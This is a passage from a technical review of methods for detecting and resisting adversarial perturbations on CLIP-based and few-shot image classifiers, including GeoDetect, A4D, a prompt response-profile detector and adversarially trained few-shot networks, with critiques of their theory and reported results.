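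The third remedy is to collect unlabelled clean images, such as other photographs from the survey's cameras. Nearest-neighbour distance, kernel density and LID work without labels. So does a Mahalanobis distance with one overall mean, but it would need at least 513 images to make the covariance invertible. Without labels, a detector can't check whether a query resembles its predicted class. An altered lynx photograph with features close to those of wildcats would go undetected as long as the reference images include wildcats. The collection might also contain attacked images.

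### GeoDetect's theorem

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies all four scores to vision-language models and gives a theoretical argument for why they should work. The argument starts from the premise that these models' embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they are spread much more widely in some directions than in others.

One of their measures is the effective rank, which is based on the singular values of the matrix of embeddings. With $\hat\sigma_i$ for these values, scaled to add up to one, it is

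$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat{\sigma}_i \log \hat{\sigma}_i\Big)$$

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. After dividing by the logarithm of the number of dimensions, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found lower values for vision-language models than for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Two other measures also indicated that the vision-language models were more anisotropic.

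As defined, these measures do not subtract the average embedding, so a perfectly round cloud of embeddings would count as anisotropic if it lay far from the origin. The theorem makes an assumption about the covariance, which does not depend on the origin, so the measurements do not test that assumption directly. The assumption is also very weak, since it requires only that the variances differ, which is true of practically any trained network.

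The argument has four steps:

1. Clean embeddings lie within a distance $\alpha$ of a manifold. Clean and attacked embeddings are both normally distributed, and the clean covariance $\Sigma$ is anisotropic.
2. The attack makes the distribution of attacked embeddings differ as much as possible from the clean one. According to the first lemma, it moves an embedding $z$ to $z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}z$ for some positive $\lambda$.
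3. According to the second lemma, this puts $z'$ at least $\gamma$ away from the manifold, where $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$.
4. If $\gamma > 3\alpha$, the average distance from $z'$ to a randomly drawn clean embedding is larger than the average distance from $z$.

The formula in step 2 pulls every embedding towards the origin, because it multiplies the embedding's coordinate in a direction with variance $s$ by $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, which is less than one. With $\lambda = 1$, variances of 9 and 0.25, and clean embeddings centred on the origin, the point (3, 0.5) moves to (0.3, 0.4). The point's average squared distance to a random clean embedding equals its squared distance from the origin plus the total variance, 9.25. This average falls from 18.5 to 9.5, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

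CLIP's embeddings lie in a narrow cone away from the origin, so shrinking them towards it could move them outside the cloud of clean embeddings. But distances between embeddings don't depend on where the origin is, so the argument shouldn't either. The formula also assumes an attacker who tries to make an image's embedding as unlike clean ones as possible, and someone who wants a lynx labelled "wildcat" has no reason to do that.

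Step 4 doesn't follow just from an attacked embedding being off the manifold. Suppose the clean embeddings are spread evenly around a circle of radius 10. The centre is 10 away from every clean embedding, while a point on the circle is 12.7 away from them on average. An attacked embedding at the centre would be off the manifold but closer to the clean embeddings, on average, than they are to each other. Normally distributed embeddings wouldn't form a circle, but it is unclear how they could also stay close to a thin manifold.

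A simpler calculation gives the theorem's conclusion for many attacks. If the attack shifts an embedding by $\delta$ and the clean embeddings have mean $\mu$, the average squared distance to a random clean embedding changes by exactly

$$\|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot(z-\mu)$$

The first term is always positive. In hundreds of dimensions, a shift in a random direction is almost perpendicular to $z - \mu$, so the second term is usually small. The average distance therefore tends to rise, with or without anisotropy. It falls only if the attack moves the embedding far enough towards the centre of the clean embeddings.

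An attack that moves a lynx onto the wildcat prototype, similar to Rozsa and colleagues' attack on face templates, can place the lynx closer to wildcats than they are to each other on average. If the average squared distance between two random wildcats is $2v$, the average squared distance between a new wildcat and a prototype made from five others is only $1.2v$.

The proof has weaknesses, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in their own attacks. They compared the embeddings of clean and attacked ImageNet-V2 images in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The attacked embeddings had more of their length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use, and the ten main directions of the clean embeddings captured the attacked ones less well.

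### GeoDetect's experiments

The models were ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-B/16. ALBEF and TCL also have a network that merges the image and text embeddings into a fused one. The tasks were zero-shot classification on five datasets and matching images with captions on Flickr30k and COCO.

The attacks changed each colour value by up to 8/255 in ten steps. One version targeted the image embedding, another the fused embedding, and a third, Co-Attack, altered the image and one word of the text together. The main experiments include neither Carlini-Wagner nor AutoAttack. A distance score may detect attacks that target the embedding more easily than attacks that only need to change a label.

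For CLIP, the detector compared each query with a random batch of 128 clean images. It used the ten nearest for the nearest-neighbour score and the 100 nearest for LID. For ALBEF and TCL, it used a batch of 64 images and the 40 nearest for LID. It calculated the mean and covariance for the Mahalanobis distance from the whole clean dataset.

The table shows results on ImageNet, the hardest of the classification datasets for these scores. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of attacks. The baseline, maximum concept matching (MCM), flags images that do not match any of the class texts well.

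| Score | CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, fused embedding attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.997 / 1.6% | 0.986 / 7.2% | 0.519 / 93.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.966 / 9.3% | 0.999 / 0.2% | 0.814 / 64.8% |
| Kernel density | 0.987 / 7.2% | 0.968 / 16.9% | 0.668 / 81.8% |
| LID | 0.993 / 1.9% | 0.919 / 29.4% | 0.788 / 67.7% |
| MCM | 0.861 / 60.4% | 0.922 / 25.4% | 0.630 / 97.6% |

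For this version of CLIP, all four scores perfectly separated clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because small, blurry CIFAR images have similar embeddings, so an attacked one stands out. In the service with 100 attacks among 100,000 queries, even the best CLIP result on ImageNet would mean detecting 95 attacks and raising about 1,600 false alarms.

Attacks on the fused embedding were much harder to detect. In the caption-matching test with TCL, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.34, so attacked images usually lay closer to their clean neighbours than clean images did. This score uses only the image encoder's output, which the attack did not target. LID, which also uses the fused embedding for these models, reached 0.84 to 0.85.

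A practical disadvantage of LID is that it combines its scores from different layers using a logistic regression trained on attacked images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked the entire test set, mixed the clean and attacked images, and used 80% of them for calibration. For CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, that is 16,000 images, about half of them attacked. The other three scores need only clean images if the operator sets the threshold by choosing a false positive rate.

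### An attacker who knows the score

In another test on caption matching, the attacker knew the model and the detection score, and tried to lower the score while disrupting the match. The attacker computed the score using a different batch of clean images than the detector did. The table gives AUROCs for attacks on CLIP's image embedding before and after the attacker adapted to the detector.

| Image encoder and dataset | Nearest neighbours | LID |
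|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Flickr30k | 1.000 → 0.678 | 0.985 → 0.838 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 1.000 → 0.745 | 0.995 → 0.931 |
| ViT-B/16, Flickr30k | 1.000 → 0.612 | 0.994 → 0.316 |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 1.000 → 0.684 | 1.000 → 0.838 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably distinguishes attacked from clean images across all models, but the table doesn't support this. The nearest-neighbour score went from nearly perfect to mediocre, and on Flickr30k it fell to about 0.51, close to chance, for both ALBEF and TCL. LID performed better in most settings, but far worse than chance with ViT-B/16 on Flickr30k.

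LID's better results may be partly due to a weak attack. Against CLIP, the attacker optimised an LID based on 20 neighbours, while the detector used 100. For attacks on ALBEF's fused embedding, LID's AUROC on Flickr30k rose from 0.743 to 0.898 when the attacker tried to evade it, so the optimisation evidently failed there. Vashagh and Razavi-Far later compared the four scores on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, also using attacks that took the detector into account, and got AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78.

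### Using GeoDetect in a few-shot task

None of the models attacked in GeoDetect learned its classes from a few labelled images. CLIP classified images using only class texts, and the versions of ALBEF and TCL used for caption matching were fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But the scores that use only the image encoder's output can be used directly with Tip-Adapter and CoOp, because both leave the image encoder unchanged.

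The 25 support images are too few to replace a batch of 128, but the results on ImageNet suggest that the reference images don't have to show the same classes as the queries. With 1,000 classes, a random batch of 128 contains no picture of a given query's class about 88% of the time, yet the nearest-neighbour score still reached 0.997. An operator could therefore try a varied collection of clean photographs of other animals as the reference set for the five-animal survey. The collection would need to resemble the survey's pictures in style and quality, because a grainy night photograph may lie far from sharp daytime ones.

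An outside reference set could also help check the support images, even in a 1-shot task. Poisoning the support set would not corrupt the reference set, and Tan and colleagues' attacks probably move a class's embeddings well away from those of clean images. However, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested only queries, and a poisoned image of a lynx could still go undetected if its embedding is close to those of clean photographs of another animal.

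## Responses to text prompts: two CLIP-based detectors

GeoDetect compares an image's embedding with those of clean photographs. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so a detector can also compare the image with written descriptions. Two detectors from 2026 do this. A4D uses ten descriptions of damaged images. The response-profile detector uses 70 descriptions of ordinary things, such as animals and vehicles, and looks for unusual patterns in how well the image matches them.

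### A4D: ten descriptions of a damaged image

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) observe that an attack shifts an image's CLIP embedding even when the change to the image is too small for a person to notice. Larger perturbations cause larger shifts, and the embeddings of attacked images tend to gather in one region. The simplest detector they tried measured how close an image's embedding was to that region. On Tiny-ImageNet it had an AUROC of 0.939 against FGSM but only 0.663 against Carlini-Wagner, and it did not use CLIP's ability to relate images to text.

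A4D (Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector) therefore describes the region in words. Its ten prompts include "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels", "An image with adversarial perturbations" and "An image that contains tampering". The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each of 200 clean images and each of the ten prompts.
2. Standardise the similarities for each prompt $j$ by subtracting their mean $m_j$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
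3. Find the first principal component $v$, the direction in which the standardised similarities of clean images vary most.
4. For a new image with similarities $u_j$, standardise with the same $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$, then project onto $v$:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\, \frac{u_j - m_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A high score suggests that an image has been altered. Suppose there are only two prompts, and clean images have mean similarities to them of 0.20 and 0.22, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. If the two similarities tend to rise and fall together, the first component is (0.71, 0.71). An altered lynx photograph with similarities of 0.23 and 0.26 has standardised values of 3 and 2, so it scores about 3.5, while the average clean image scores 0.

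The component could equally be (−0.71, −0.71), because a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. The altered lynx would then score −3.5, and a detector that flags high scores would miss it. Krakover and colleagues state that higher scores mean an attack is more likely, but they give no rule for choosing the sign. A user could choose the sign that gives the ten entries of $v$ a positive sum, so that images matching the descriptions of damage usually score higher. This requires no attacked images, but it assumes that attacks raise the similarities, and it works poorly if the entries have mixed signs.

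The first component can have mixed signs because Krakover and colleagues chose prompts whose similarities correlate only weakly, so that different prompts would respond to different attacks. If the two similarities in the example tended to move in opposite directions, the first component would be (0.71, −0.71) and the altered lynx would score only 0.7. With completely uncorrelated prompts, every direction would explain the same variance, and chance would determine the component. The component describes how clean images differ from one another, but attacks may change images in other ways.

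The component worked in practice, but only slightly better than a plain average. Across seven attacks on one classifier, its mean AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.910 for converting each of the ten similarities to a percentile and averaging the percentiles.

Krakover and colleagues call A4D zero-shot because it needs no attacked images to run, but they used some to design it. They picked the prompts by hand for their performance on validation data, and the wording mattered a lot. "A noisy image" hardly separated clean images from attacked ones, although it means much the same as "An image with noise". They also used attacked images to choose the principal component over the percentile rules.

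### A4D's results on ordinary classifiers

The victims were four conventional image classifiers, three of them convolutional and one (DeiT-Small) a transformer. CLIP served only as the detector. Two of the attacks are new here. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and takes the smallest step to the nearest class border. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares and needs only the classifier's outputs. All attacks with a budget used 8/255. The AUROCs were:

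| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| AutoAttack | 0.998 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| Square | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.780 | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| DeepFool | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.635 |

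These results are probably all from Tiny-ImageNet. Krakover and colleagues do not say which dataset they used, but the DeiT-Small figures match those from the Tiny-ImageNet test in which they chose the principal component. The DeiT-Small figures may therefore be slightly optimistic.

They also tested A4D on *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024), a collection of street-level photographs labelled by road surface. The dataset was released after CLIP, so good results on it would suggest that A4D does not depend on CLIP having seen the test images in training. But they give no separate figures for it, so the table is evidence about Tiny-ImageNet only.

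Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were the hardest attacks to detect on every classifier. Krakover and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the perturbations. CLIP is sensitive to noise, and most of the attacks add what looks like noise, but these two mainly change the image along its existing edges. To check this explanation, the researchers compared the edges in each perturbation with those in the original image, using 200 images per attack, and found higher correlations for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

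Perturbation size is another likely reason, since both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. Krakover and colleagues also ran a standard wavelet-based estimate of image noise as a baseline. It matched or beat A4D against FGSM on three of the four classifiers, but its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.509 on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, so they evidently added almost no measurable noise. The correlation test can't separate the two explanations, because the attacks that follow edges also minimise perturbation size.

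A4D is classifier-agnostic in that it needs no information about the classifier, but its performance also depends on which classifier is attacked. Against the basic iterative method, its AUROC ranged from 0.994 on Wide-ResNet to 0.832 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A Mahalanobis detector did better than A4D on ConvNeXt-Tiny, with an average of 0.889 against 0.850, although Krakover and colleagues had tuned the Mahalanobis detector separately for each attack.

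### Earlier detectors built on CLIP

Krakover and colleagues describe A4D as, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt to use CLIP for this task. That holds only for a narrow definition of the task. Mumcu and Yilmaz, in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, had already used CLIP, without further training, to detect attacks on video classifiers. They give CLIP the same class names as the victim and compare the victim's class probabilities $p_a$ with CLIP's probabilities $p_c$:

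$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{KL}(p_a \| p_c) + D_{KL}(p_c \| p_a)\big]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The detector flags a video as suspicious when the divergence exceeds a threshold set using only clean videos. The AUROC averaged 0.736 over four attacks on four classifiers. Replacing $p_a$ with a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the victim's top class raised the average to 0.911, because most of the attacks caused wrong predictions with low confidence.

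Unlike A4D, this test needs the victim's output and the class names. It also needs a comparison model that recognises the classes. Mumcu and Yilmaz applied the same test to traffic signs in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection* (2024). The AUROC averaged 0.94 with a small vision-language model that they had trained on the signs, but was 0.43 with CLIP. A few-shot user could compare a prototypical network with zero-shot CLIP in this way if CLIP recognises the class names. If the few-shot classifier is built on CLIP, an attack may mislead both models at once, and then they would not disagree.

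Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, had also built a detector on CLIP, but theirs needs attacked examples for training. They trained an adapter and prompt vectors to separate clean photographs of faces from altered ones. When trained on one attack and tested on another, the detector usually labelled more than 98% of images correctly. The worst result came from training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM, which the team considers unlike the other attacks. Accuracy was 94.5%, but the F1 score averaged over the clean and adversarial classes was only 84.4%.

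Other detectors, including GeoDetect and *TTP* (2026), which pads images at test time, address attacks on vision-language models themselves. A4D seems to be new in that it uses CLIP, without further training, to detect attacks on other image classifiers and needs no information from those classifiers.

### The response profile: 70 prompts and 43 features

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They expect that when an attack moves an image towards a wrong class, it also disturbs the image's similarity to many other texts. Their detector summarises the list of 70 similarities, $s(x)$, in 43 features, which a small neural network then classifies.

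| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | 30 | Sum of positive similarities, mean, spread and maximum for each group, plus how evenly the sums are divided and how far the top group leads |
| Prompt graph | 8 | Whether prompts with related meanings have similar values |
| Deviation from clean images | 2 | Mahalanobis distance within each of the two strongest groups |
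| Stability | 2 | How much the embedding and the similarities change when the image changes slightly |
| Embedding length | 1 | Length of the image embedding |

The prompt graph links each prompt to the prompts with the closest text embeddings. Its main feature, the graph energy, adds up the squared differences between linked prompts:

$$E(x) = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link. As an invented example, suppose three animal prompts are all linked with weight 1, and a clean lynx has similarities of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 to them. The energy is 0.0006. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21, it rises to 0.0056, even though the top similarity is the same. Four more features describe how these differences are distributed over the prompts. The last three come from smoothing the similarities over the graph, which mixes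 15% of the neighbours' average into each value at every step, and comparing the result with the original.

For the stability features, the detector makes three slightly changed copies of the image, using small shifts, mild blur and small changes such as contrast. With $z$ for the embedding, scaled to length one, and $a(x)$ for a changed copy, one of the two features is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a} z(x)\cdot z(a(x))$$

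The other detector uses the average change in the image's 70 similarities to text prompts when the image is shifted or blurred. This resembles feature squeezing, but uses CLIP similarities instead of class probabilities. The perturbation may work less well on the altered copy, and an attacked image's embedding would then move more than a clean one's.

Some of the 43 features are redundant. According to the formulas, the detector measures the embedding's length after scaling the embedding to length one, so that feature never varies. The average local difference in the graph is always $E(x)/35$, so it is identical to the graph energy once the detector standardises its features. If all the similarities in a group are positive, their sum is the mean times the number of prompts. The redundancy does not harm accuracy, but the profile contains less information than its size suggests.

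The group sums also differ little from one another. For a photograph of a ship, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an entropy of 1.923, close to the 1.946 that seven equal groups would give. The detector therefore needs training to pick up the small differences. Its network has three hidden layers and about 52,000 weights, and it learns from clean and attacked images while CLIP stays unchanged.

### Results on zero-shot CLIP

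The victim was zero-shot CLIP with prompts such as "a photo of a ship", and the detector used the same image encoder. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three encoders on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), and on STL-10 with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Besides PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, they used MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to PGD's steps, and a flow attack, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

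The standard tests used a separate detector for each attack, trained on 70% of the images and tested on 15%. AUROCs ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. The cross-attack tests used only PGD for training and the other four attacks for testing, and AUROCs ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. The table shows the results for the ViT-B/16 encoder, along with a baseline that uses only CLIP's highest class probability.

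| Dataset and attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.944 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | – | 0.674 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.626 |
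| STL-10, MI-FGSM | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.697 |
| STL-10, flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.748 |
| STL-10, AutoAttack | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.882 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 0.982 | – | 0.994 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.9998 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MI-FGSM | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, flow | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.995 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.9996 |

Carlini-Wagner and the flow attack are the most informative cross-attack tests, because MI-FGSM and AutoAttack are closely related to PGD. Detectors trained only on PGD did well on both, with AUROCs between 0.901 and 0.987 across all encoders and datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran AutoAttack in a fallback mode with 20 fixed steps, so the 0.998 there may be weak evidence of how well the detector handles the full attack.

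The Carlini-Wagner results are not comparable with A4D's. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a margin of 10, so the attack aims for odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong class. An attack that stops at the decision boundary would move the embedding less and would probably be harder to detect.

That margin may also explain why confidence alone did so well on Tiny-ImageNet. With 200 classes, CLIP often has low confidence on clean images. An attack that reaches a margin of 10 gives the wrong class a probability of at least 99%, so high confidence suggests an attack. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, confidence beat the profile detector on four of the five attacks, even though the profile detector had trained on each of them. Confidence did less well with the other encoders. It beat the profile detector on two attacks with ViT-B/32 and on none with ConvNeXt, where its AUROC against the flow attack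 was only 0.681.

The detector trained only on PGD is the fairer comparison for an attack nobody has seen before. Confidence beat that detector in eight of 12 tests on Tiny-ImageNet, but in only two of 24 on the other two datasets combined. The Tiny-ImageNet result is a poor guide to few-shot tasks because a 5-way task has even fewer classes than CIFAR-10, so clean queries will often have high confidence too.

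### Stability helps most and costs most

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested which features matter by removing groups of them and retraining the detector. They ran this test for PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Features | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| With deviation from clean images | 0.953 | 76.5% |
| With prompt graph | 0.967 | 84.0% |
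| With stability | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| With prompt graph and deviation | 0.972 | 86.6% |
| With prompt graph and stability | 0.986 | 92.2% |
| All 43 | 0.987 | 92.9% |

The two stability features raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points, more than the eight graph features did. The deviation features added less than one point when the other feature groups were included, so a user could probably leave them out, along with the covariance matrices they require.

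Measuring stability is slow because the image encoder has to process the original image and three copies. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, the full detector took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13 without the copies and 6 for the confidence baseline. Judging by the ablation, leaving out the copies would lower the detection rate from about 93% to 87%.

### What a few-shot user could take over

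The two detectors need different things:

| | A4D | Response profile |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 200, without labels | Clean training images for the reference statistics and the network |
| Attacked images | None to run it, some to choose the prompts | Examples of at least one attack |
| Access to the victim | None | None to score an image, but the training attacks targeted the victim |
| Encoder passes per image | 1 | 4, or 1 without stability |
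| Victims tested | Four ordinary classifiers | Zero-shot CLIP |

A user of Tip-Adapter or CoOp could use A4D's ten prompts unchanged. If the detector uses the same version of CLIP, the classifier has already computed the image embedding, and A4D adds only ten comparisons with stored text embeddings. For a prototypical network or MAML, the user would run CLIP as a separate model, as Krakover and colleagues did. The same solution works for LoRA or full fine-tuning. Keeping a copy of the original CLIP for detection requires an extra encoder pass, but the user does not need to reset the detector each time the classifier's weights change.

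The 25 support images of a 5-way 5-shot task are too few to replace the 200 clean ones. If the true correlation between two prompts is 0.3, an estimate from 25 images typically has an error of about 0.19, compared with 0.06 for 200 images. The first component depends on 45 such correlations. But A4D needs no labels, so the wildlife survey could use other photographs from the same cameras. A user with very few clean images may do better with the plain average of percentiles, which does not use correlations and has no arbitrary sign.

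Grainy photographs are a likely source of false alarms. A clean picture of a lynx at night may fit the prompt "An image with noise", so A4D could score it highly. Krakover and colleagues acknowledge that their clean images must be representative of those the detector will receive. Neither they nor Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported false-alarm rates on images with ordinary noise or compression.

The profile detector's 70 prompts and its graph also need no change for new classes, because they do not contain the victim's class names. It is less certain that its trained network will work on new classes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe splitting their data by image rather than by class, so their results don't show how the detector performs on animals absent from training. As with ML-LOO, the user would have to train it on attacks against the training classes and hope that it works on new ones. A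 task such as sorting X-rays, which fits none of the seven groups well, would be a harder test.

Neither team attacked a few-shot classifier. The profile detector's results on zero-shot CLIP are the closest evidence for CLIP-based few-shot classifiers such as Tip-Adapter and CoOp, which use the same kind of image embedding. However, an attack on Tip-Adapter has to overcome the stored support images as well as the class texts, so it may move the embedding differently. The evidence for A4D is less direct because its tests used perturbations made for other networks, which affected CLIP only incidentally. An attack on CLIP deliberately changes the embedding that A4D examines, and may move it further, but not necessarily towards descriptions of damage.

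An attacker can also target the similarities between the image and the text prompts. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), pixel changes of only 1/255 reduced the AUROC of a CLIP score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.947 to below 0.1. The profile detector still had average AUROCs of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10 against attacks designed to account for it.

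Both detectors score one image at a time without using the support set, so a user could also run them on the support images, even in a 1-shot task. They may respond differently to poisoned support images, though, and the profile detector has not been trained on attacks such as ASP. A4D needs no such training, and PGD-style poisoning with a budget of 12/255 may well add enough noise for A4D to detect with its prompts. Testing this would be simple, because Tan and colleagues' attacks already provide a way to make the poisoned sets.

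## Hardened few-shot classifiers and rules for rejecting images

The detectors described so far leave the classifier unchanged, so any attack they miss still succeeds. Adversarial training instead hardens the classifier by training it on attacked images with their correct labels. A hardened classifier needs no threshold and flags no images, but it labels fewer clean images correctly, and attacks still often fool it. Two other defences fall between hardening and detection. Multi-Shield rejects images on which a classifier and CLIP disagree, and test-time gates for CLIP repair suspicious images.

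### Adversarial querying

Adversarial training usually needs many images per class, which a few-shot user doesn't have. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, therefore harden the classifier earlier, while it trains on episodes from the training classes, and rely on the robustness carrying over to new classes. Their method, adversarial querying, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

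$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is a support set, $(x,y)$ is a query with its label, and $F_{A(\theta,S)}$ is the classifier after it has learned from $S$. In each episode, the classifier learns from clean support images, PGD perturbs the queries, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed queries. A user can later teach the classifier new classes from clean images in the ordinary way, without extra computation.

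The table gives accuracy in 5-way tasks, first on clean queries and then on queries attacked by PGD with a budget of 8/255. R2-D2 is a few-shot method that keeps the encoder fixed and fits a linear classifier to the support embeddings.

| Classifier and training | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, ordinary | 43.3% / 0.0% | 70.2% / 0.0% | 79.7% / 0.0% |
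| Prototypical network, adversarial querying | 33.3% / 17.7% | 52.0% / 28.0% | 63.5% / 40.1% |
| R2-D2, ordinary | 55.2% / 0.0% | 73.0% / 0.0% | 82.8% / 0.0% |
| R2-D2, adversarial querying | 37.9% / 20.6% | 57.9% / 31.5% | 69.3% / 44.8% |

Adversarial querying clearly helps, but it lowered R2-D2's clean accuracy by 15 points in 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet, and the model still mislabelled more than two-thirds of attacked queries. With one labelled image per class, the hardened prototypical network's accuracy under attack was below the 20% expected from guessing.

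Goldblum and colleagues also tried attacking the support images during MAML training. On miniImageNet, this left accuracy on attacked queries at about 23% and lowered clean accuracy from 33% to 30%. They also tried a method that needs less computation, attacking the support images only when an ordinary MAML classifier learns the new classes. That classifier got under 2% of attacked queries right, so the robustness evidently has to come from the earlier training.

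### Closing part of the gap

Training on episodes may not be essential. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, gave the encoder ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes at once and then changed how it computes prototypes. They average each support embedding $z_j$ with the means $\mu^b_i$ of the $m$ closest training classes:

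$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z_j + \sum_{i \in S_j} \mu^b_i\Big)$$

They used $m = 2$ and, in 5-shot tasks, averaged the five results. A few photographs of a lynx may be unrepresentative, and the means of similar animals pull the prototype towards a more reliable position. In 5-shot tasks on the CUB bird photographs, this method reached 71.5% accuracy on clean queries and 44.3% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 68.4% and 37.1% for adversarial querying. On miniImageNet, with the same type of network, its lead under attack was only about one percentage point.

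Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, combine both kinds of training in a method called RESISTANCE. One copy of the network, with weights $\theta_s$, trains on episodes as a prototypical network. Another, with weights $\theta_c$, trains as an ordinary classifier of all the training classes. Both learn from clean and attacked images, and the method keeps a running average of their weights:

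$$\theta_u \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_u + 0.01\,\big(0.5\,\theta_s + 0.5\,\theta_c\big)$$

From the 40th pass through the training data, the method copies this average back into both networks every ten steps, which keeps them from drifting apart. At test time, the averaged network computes the embeddings, and a logistic regression fitted to the support images classifies the queries.

The next table compares RESISTANCE with adversarial querying and with the 2022 method of Dong, Wang and colleagues, which trains only on the full list of classes. All three used a ResNet-12. The second figure in each cell is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

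| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 41.9% / 17.8% | 64.5% / 25.7% | 65.8% / 41.6% |
| 2022 method | 45.8% / 32.6% | 64.6% / 47.6% | 67.0% / 50.9% |
| RESISTANCE | 50.3% / 33.7% | 68.8% / 50.5% | 74.8% / 58.8% |

Under attack on miniImageNet 5-shot tasks, RESISTANCE was nearly twice as accurate as adversarial querying, but it still mislabeled half of the queries. At an attack strength of 12/255, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 44.1%. Robustness also transferred less well to new classes from a different dataset. After training on CIFAR-FS, RESISTANCE correctly classified 56.0% of clean miniImageNet queries and 35.0% of attacked ones.

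Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, report much higher numbers. Their classifier represents classes by normal distributions and compares distributions $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;dz$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Training includes images with random noise and images attacked with FGSM. On miniImageNet 5-shot tasks, accuracy was 88.1% on clean queries, 78.0% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.10$, and 66.0% with $\varepsilon = 0.30$. Without the adversarial training, accuracy under these two attacks was 50.5% and 35.6%, respectively.

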